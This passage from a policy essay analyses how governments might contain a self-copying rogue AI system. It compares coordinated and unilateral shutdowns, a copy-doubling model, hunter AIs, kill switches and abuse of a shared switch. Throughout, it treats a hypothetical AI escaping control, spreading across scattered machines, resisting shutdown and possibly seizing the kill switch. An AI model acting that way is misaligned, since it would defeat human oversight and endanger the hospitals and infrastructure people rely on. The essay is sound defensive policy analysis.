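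A government would therefore be releasing software designed to spread, change and resist its opponents. Ideally, the vermin would contain a kill switch for use after the emergency, but Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it against the vermin. Without one, the vermin could go on paralysing hospital computers long after the rogue system was gone. If people lost control of them, they would also be a rogue AI by Vermeer's definition.

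The hunter/killer has a similar problem. It must be capable enough to defeat the rogue AI while remaining under human control, and Vermeer thinks these requirements may be incompatible. Every restriction could put it at a disadvantage against a system that had none. But a government could give it entire data centres to run on, whereas the rogue AI might have to find computing power on many scattered devices. That advantage might make up for the restrictions.

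Other countries might also mistake the hunter for an attack. If it entered a Chinese bank's network to look for copies, the bank's engineers would see an American program breaking in. They might spend their time fighting the hunter, which would help the rogue AI.

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but still finds them highly speculative. He suggests using all three in layers, with AI tools first, an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and a nuclear pulse as a last resort. But a shutdown would make it harder for the hunter AI to reach infected computers, and a pulse could destroy the data centres it runs on.

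### The case for being able to act alone

National capacity is still useful despite these weaknesses, because a government that can act alone can start as soon as its own officials are convinced. If B is in a civil war, there may be no official in B who can both agree to a shutdown and carry it out, and a veto may keep the Security Council from helping. A government that had prepared only for cooperation would then have few ways to protect its people.

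A state's ability to act alone may also lead rivals to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not rush to adopt verification without a strong reason, and that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary stop unless someone could detect and prevent violations. A government that knows others can disable its project has a reason to offer inspections.

Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons while the United States was preparing to bomb it, which gives this argument some support. However, Syria was far weaker than the United States. China could retaliate in kind, so a similar threat might lead it to hide its data centres and protect them better.

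A capacity's usefulness also depends on how threatening it looks. If B's government had collapsed, A could save lives by remotely disconnecting a data centre in B, and engineers could reconnect it later. But A would have to find a weakness in B's network in advance and keep it secret. If B discovered this in peacetime, it would probably assume that A was preparing for war. And while the weakness remained, criminals or the rogue AI could find it too.

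Preparations at home cause much less alarm. Players in the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe favoured such defensive steps whoever was to blame. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a broader strategy for the United States. The country would make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military forces, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

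A rival might still see those military preparations as a threat, but it would have no reason to fear tested backups in hospitals. A could safely switch off its own data centres sooner if more of its hospitals could manage without the model.

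## Coordinated containment and unilateral shutdown compared

Coordinated containment and unilateral shutdown both let country A switch off machines at home, so they differ mainly in what happens to the copies of the AI system in countries B and C.

| | Coordinated containment | Unilateral shutdown | What preparation can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days if governments have to negotiate, minutes if they have already authorised the measure | Minutes at home; abroad, it depends on whether A already has a way in | Nearly everything |
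| Reach | Known sites in every state that takes part | Sites at home, plus any abroad that A can find and disable | Which states have joined |
| Error | Several governments can check the evidence | One government can act on its own mistake | Whether the checks use separate evidence |
| Collateral damage | Local operators can move hospitals to a backup first | A may not know who relies on a foreign machine | Whether the backups exist |
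| Escalation | Low, because the host has agreed | Low at home, high abroad | Little |
| Reversibility | Engineers on site can reconnect machines | Easy at home; A can't restore a data centre it has bombed | Whether A has a milder option than force |
| Openness to abuse | Several governments could misuse it together | One government can misuse it alone | Limits such as expiry dates and multiple keys |

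Each approach has one advantage that preparation can't remove. A government acting alone will always need fewer people to agree, and a coordinated measure that B has accepted is not an attack on B, even if it goes badly.

Most of the other differences depend on preparation, without which coordination could be very slow. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A duty officer in Beijing who already had permission to disconnect a listed data centre would not have to wait for the leadership to decide.

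Whether a mistake does lasting harm depends on both the measure and who orders it. On November 9, 1979, American air-defence aircraft took off because a recorded exercise was mistakenly sent out as a real missile warning. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026), built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, and commanders recalled the aircraft. Isolating a data centre can similarly be undone, unlike the nuclear pulse that Vermeer examined.

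Barnett and Scher compare broader strategies in a similar way. They rate the risk of war as low under their Off Switch and Halt strategy, but high under both a US race for dominance and a system of mutual sabotage threats. However, they give the Off Switch and sabotage the same middling rating for the risk of a lasting harmful regime. Both favour the Off Switch, and their ratings concern years of policy, so the ratings are only weak evidence about an emergency lasting hours.

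### How much time a shutdown buys

A simple model with invented figures can help weigh an action's speed against its reach. Suppose the number of running copies doubles every *d* hours, and an action removes a share *s* of them. The number returns to its old level after *d* × log2(1/(1 − *s*)) hours, where the logarithm is the number of doublings needed. If copies double every 12 hours, this takes about 16 hours after removing 60% of them and about 80 hours after removing 99%.

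Suppose there are 1,000 copies: 600 in A, 390 in B and C, and ten on machines that no government has found. Copies multiply wherever they are. A can stop its 600 immediately, but B and C need 24 hours to agree.

| Copies running | A acts alone at hour 0 | All three act at hour 24 | A acts at hour 0, B and C at hour 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after hour 0 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Just before hour 24 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
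| Just after hour 24 | 1,600 | 40 | 40 |
| Hour 48 | 6,400 | 160 | 160 |

Once all three governments have acted, one-fortieth as many copies remain as if A had acted alone. The delay does not change this ratio, because growth multiplies the remaining copies by the same factor whether removal comes early or late. In this model, wider reach therefore always leaves fewer copies in the end than an earlier start.

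The delay still leaves more copies running at first. Over the first 24 hours, the total is about 52,000 copy-hours if everyone waits, compared with about 21,000 if A acts immediately. If harm is proportional to copy-hours, waiting for all three governments leads to less total harm than A acting alone only from about hour 37. That later advantage would not make up for severe early harm, such as the system blacking out a city at hour 3.

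Copies may also move to places that no party controls. Suppose the share that the three governments can remove starts at 99% and falls by one percentage point for every hour they talk. After 24 hours they can remove only 75%, leaving 1,000 copies, which is still fewer than the 1,600 left if A acts alone. After 39 hours they can remove only 60%, leaving the same 1,600 copies as if A had acted alone.

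Doubling can't continue at this rate for long. If each copy needs 16 chips, 1,000 copies use 16,000. After ten doublings, which take five days, the system would need 16.4 million chips, about four-fifths of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Growth would slow well before then as free chips ran out, and switching off A's chips would slow it further. The model therefore probably overstates how quickly a large system recovers. But it may understate how quickly stored copies could restore the system, since many could start at once. It also treats every copy as equally dangerous, although one with access to a power grid could matter more than a thousand without it.

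### One state, several states, or a state that refuses

A has no reason to wait for other governments if the system runs only in A. It should still warn B and C immediately, in case it is wrong about where the system is running. If one copy in 100 has escaped, B and C have about 80 hours to find it before the system grows back to its old size.

Even a domestic shutdown needs preparation. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The consultation should be quick if all three agencies have deputies on call. But players in Smith and colleagues' RAND exercise thought the government would struggle to shut down machines such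 as robots and driverless vehicles. Many of these might be imported, so shutting them down on American soil could require help from foreign manufacturers.

If the system is running in several states that are willing to cooperate, coordinated containment is clearly better than A acting alone. It is harder to decide whether A should wait for the others before acting at home. In the table, acting immediately leaves the same 40 copies at hour 24 as waiting does, with far fewer running before then. But this assumes the system doesn't react. If A's shutdown prompts the remaining copies to start doubling every six hours, the ten on unknown machines become 160 by hour 24, compared with 40 if A had waited.

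A should therefore wait only if the system is hostile and B and C can act very soon, perhaps within an hour or two. In an accident, there is no opponent to alert, so A should act at once.

The hardest case is a system hosted by a state that refuses to act. Suppose B hosts 19% of the copies, another 1% are on unknown machines, and A and C stop the remaining 80%. This gives them about 28 hours. In that time, A and C could cut their own ends of the cables to B, show B their evidence, offer engineers, or find a backup for B's hospitals. The sanctions and visa bans suggested in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would take much longer to work.

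If A destroyed B's data centres as well, the total removed would rise to 99% and the time gained to 80 hours. The attack would add only 52 hours, would risk war, and would probably end any chance that B's police would help look for the remaining copies. Force makes sense in this model only if it would eliminate the system, or if the damage expected in those 52 hours is worse than the danger of war. Disconnecting the data centres remotely would gain the same time with less risk, though B might still treat it as an attack.

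### Combining the two

Governments can combine the two approaches in the same emergency. The simplest way is for A to shut down its own systems at once and ask B and C to do the same. This should calm a crisis, because A has interfered with nobody else's machines and has made its warning more believable by giving up the use of its own. It also gives A no reason to strike early. The main risk is that B sees A's data centres shut down and thinks A is protecting them before launching a cyberattack. A should send the warning at the same time as the shutdown order, or just before.

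The request would need evidence, which the developer may not want to share. OpenAI's September letter to US lawmakers about its response to the Hugging Face attack did not include a log of the hack, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. Representative Greg Casar criticised the omission. If members of Congress didn't get the log, a foreign government could hardly count on getting one during an emergency.

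Another combination is an automatic measure lasting perhaps two days, followed by a vote on whether to continue. Gruetzemacher compares automatic measures to the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall rapidly and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when it exceeds safety limits. He thinks governments could install them for AI now with fairly little political difficulty. For hostile systems, he prefers deliberate steps, each needing approval at a higher level than the last. He thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for shutting down widespread infrastructure because a false alarm would do so much damage.

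An automatic measure removes much of the reason to strike early if it isolates every party's listed data centres at the same time, because no party is put at a disadvantage by waiting. It works less well if the list is uneven. For example, if country A's military sites are exempt and country B's are not, B might withdraw its sites as soon as an alarm looked likely. The measure also should not act on other countries' networks without their agreement. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns in The Straits Times article that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might retaliate before understanding what had happened.

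The riskiest combination allows unilateral action abroad after a fixed deadline. Suppose a treaty gives B 12 hours to isolate a data centre, after which A may disconnect it remotely. At first, A has to wait and B's officials have a reason to decide. But as the deadline approaches, B may start blocking A's access or attack first, and A may feel it has to act to keep its threats believable. A might also declare an emergency early so that the 12 hours start sooner. And if Freeman is right about how long Beijing takes to reply, the 12 hours could pass before anyone in authority had considered the request, and A would be treating a slow answer as a refusal.

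Some changes would make a deadline safer. B could pause the deadline by isolating the data centre while it disputed the evidence. Once the deadline passed, A could use only reversible measures, and any use of force would still need the Security Council's approval. B would also have to accept the whole arrangement in advance. Otherwise, the deadline is an ultimatum and probably makes an early strike more likely.

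### Abuse and hijacking

A mechanism that can stop AI systems in many countries could be misused. The governments that control it could call a model dangerous because it helps dissidents, or shut down the services of a country they wanted to punish. If most of the economy depended on AI, the threat of a shutdown might be enough to keep a regime in power. An attacker who took over the mechanism could stop hospitals in every participating country at once. A rogue AI could use the mechanism to disable the systems defending against it.

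Barnett and Scher reply that careful design and enforcement by several countries can reduce the danger of authoritarian abuse. Defenders of a shared mechanism can add that rejecting it would still leave individual governments with the power to shut down AI systems. In June, the US government took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide without asking any other country.

The reply is fairly convincing on hijacking. Suppose each secret key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. If a shutdown order needs two keys out of three, the chance that a thief can issue one is about 0.12% a year. If ten countries each keep a secret tool for disabling foreign data centres, each with the same 2% risk, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 18%. A single national tool would probably reach fewer machines, so each theft would do less harm, but a theft would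 be much more likely.

A shared switch is also vulnerable to sabotage, which extra keys don't prevent. Gruetzemacher wants a circuit-breaker to disconnect systems by default if it is compromised. This protects against an AI that disables the breaker, but it would let somebody cause an outage without any keys, by damaging the breaker.

The reply is weaker on abuse by the governments that hold the keys. If a shutdown needs two keys and the United States and China hold one each, neither can shut down the other's systems alone, but together they can shut down everyone else's. Enforcement by several countries protects a state only if that state or one of its allies has a say in the decision. A short list of permitted measures with expiry dates would limit the harm, as would a mechanism that can stop machines but not read what they are doing. But inspectors need some of that information to check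 compliance, so governments can't remove this danger completely without giving up verification.

### What governments have practised

No published exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested several governments trying to contain the same AI system. The closest is probably RAND's, although every player had an American role. Players expected international cooperation to be hard to arrange in the time available, and wanted a back channel to Beijing set up beforehand. But they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, so American officials might ask for help and issue threats in the same week. One group pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications needed for both cooperation and deterrence.

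RAND's *Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven more games between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China exploited public anger about AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to identify the attacker in time, and they considered coordination with allies essential but underdeveloped. The games were about hostile influence campaigns, so they offer only indirect evidence about containment.

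Other exercises have involved similar scenarios. In one described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab, followed by signs of foreign interference. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a day-long exercise that CIGI held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. The paper urges governments to start preparing for the most challenging scenarios immediately, but describes its findings as preliminary.

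On October 16, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 countries intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026). They had not announced a date. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the exercises will deal with attacks on banks. They would not test the most difficult relationship, the one with China, because China is not a G7 member.

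Governments already know how to run large joint exercises. NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026 involved about 1,800 people from 34 countries over seven days, most of them connecting from home, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026). Each national team had lawyers available. One of Ireland's two teams lost control of its virtual energy grid for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering it. AI was only a small part of the exercise, and the teams defended digital versions of their own countries. The European Union practised political decisions in a separate exercise that ended on November 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU concludes major crisis drill tackling hybrid threats, NATO coordination testing* (2026). Its scenarios affected several countries, and it included debates among political leaders and coordination with NATO staff.

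An AI containment exercise could combine these elements, with separate teams for A, B and C that see different evidence and have their own reasons to delay. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes AI exercises that would measure how long responders take to assess an alert, how widely they adopt countermeasures, how long an intruder remains in a system and how good the resulting disclosures are. It leaves the question of how to handle actors who refuse to comply to future work. For containment, organisers would also need to record when each government acted and what share of the copies it stopped, so that measurements from the exercise could replace the invented figures in the model.

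They would have to label every message clearly as part of an exercise, because the 1979 false alarm started with a recording made for one.
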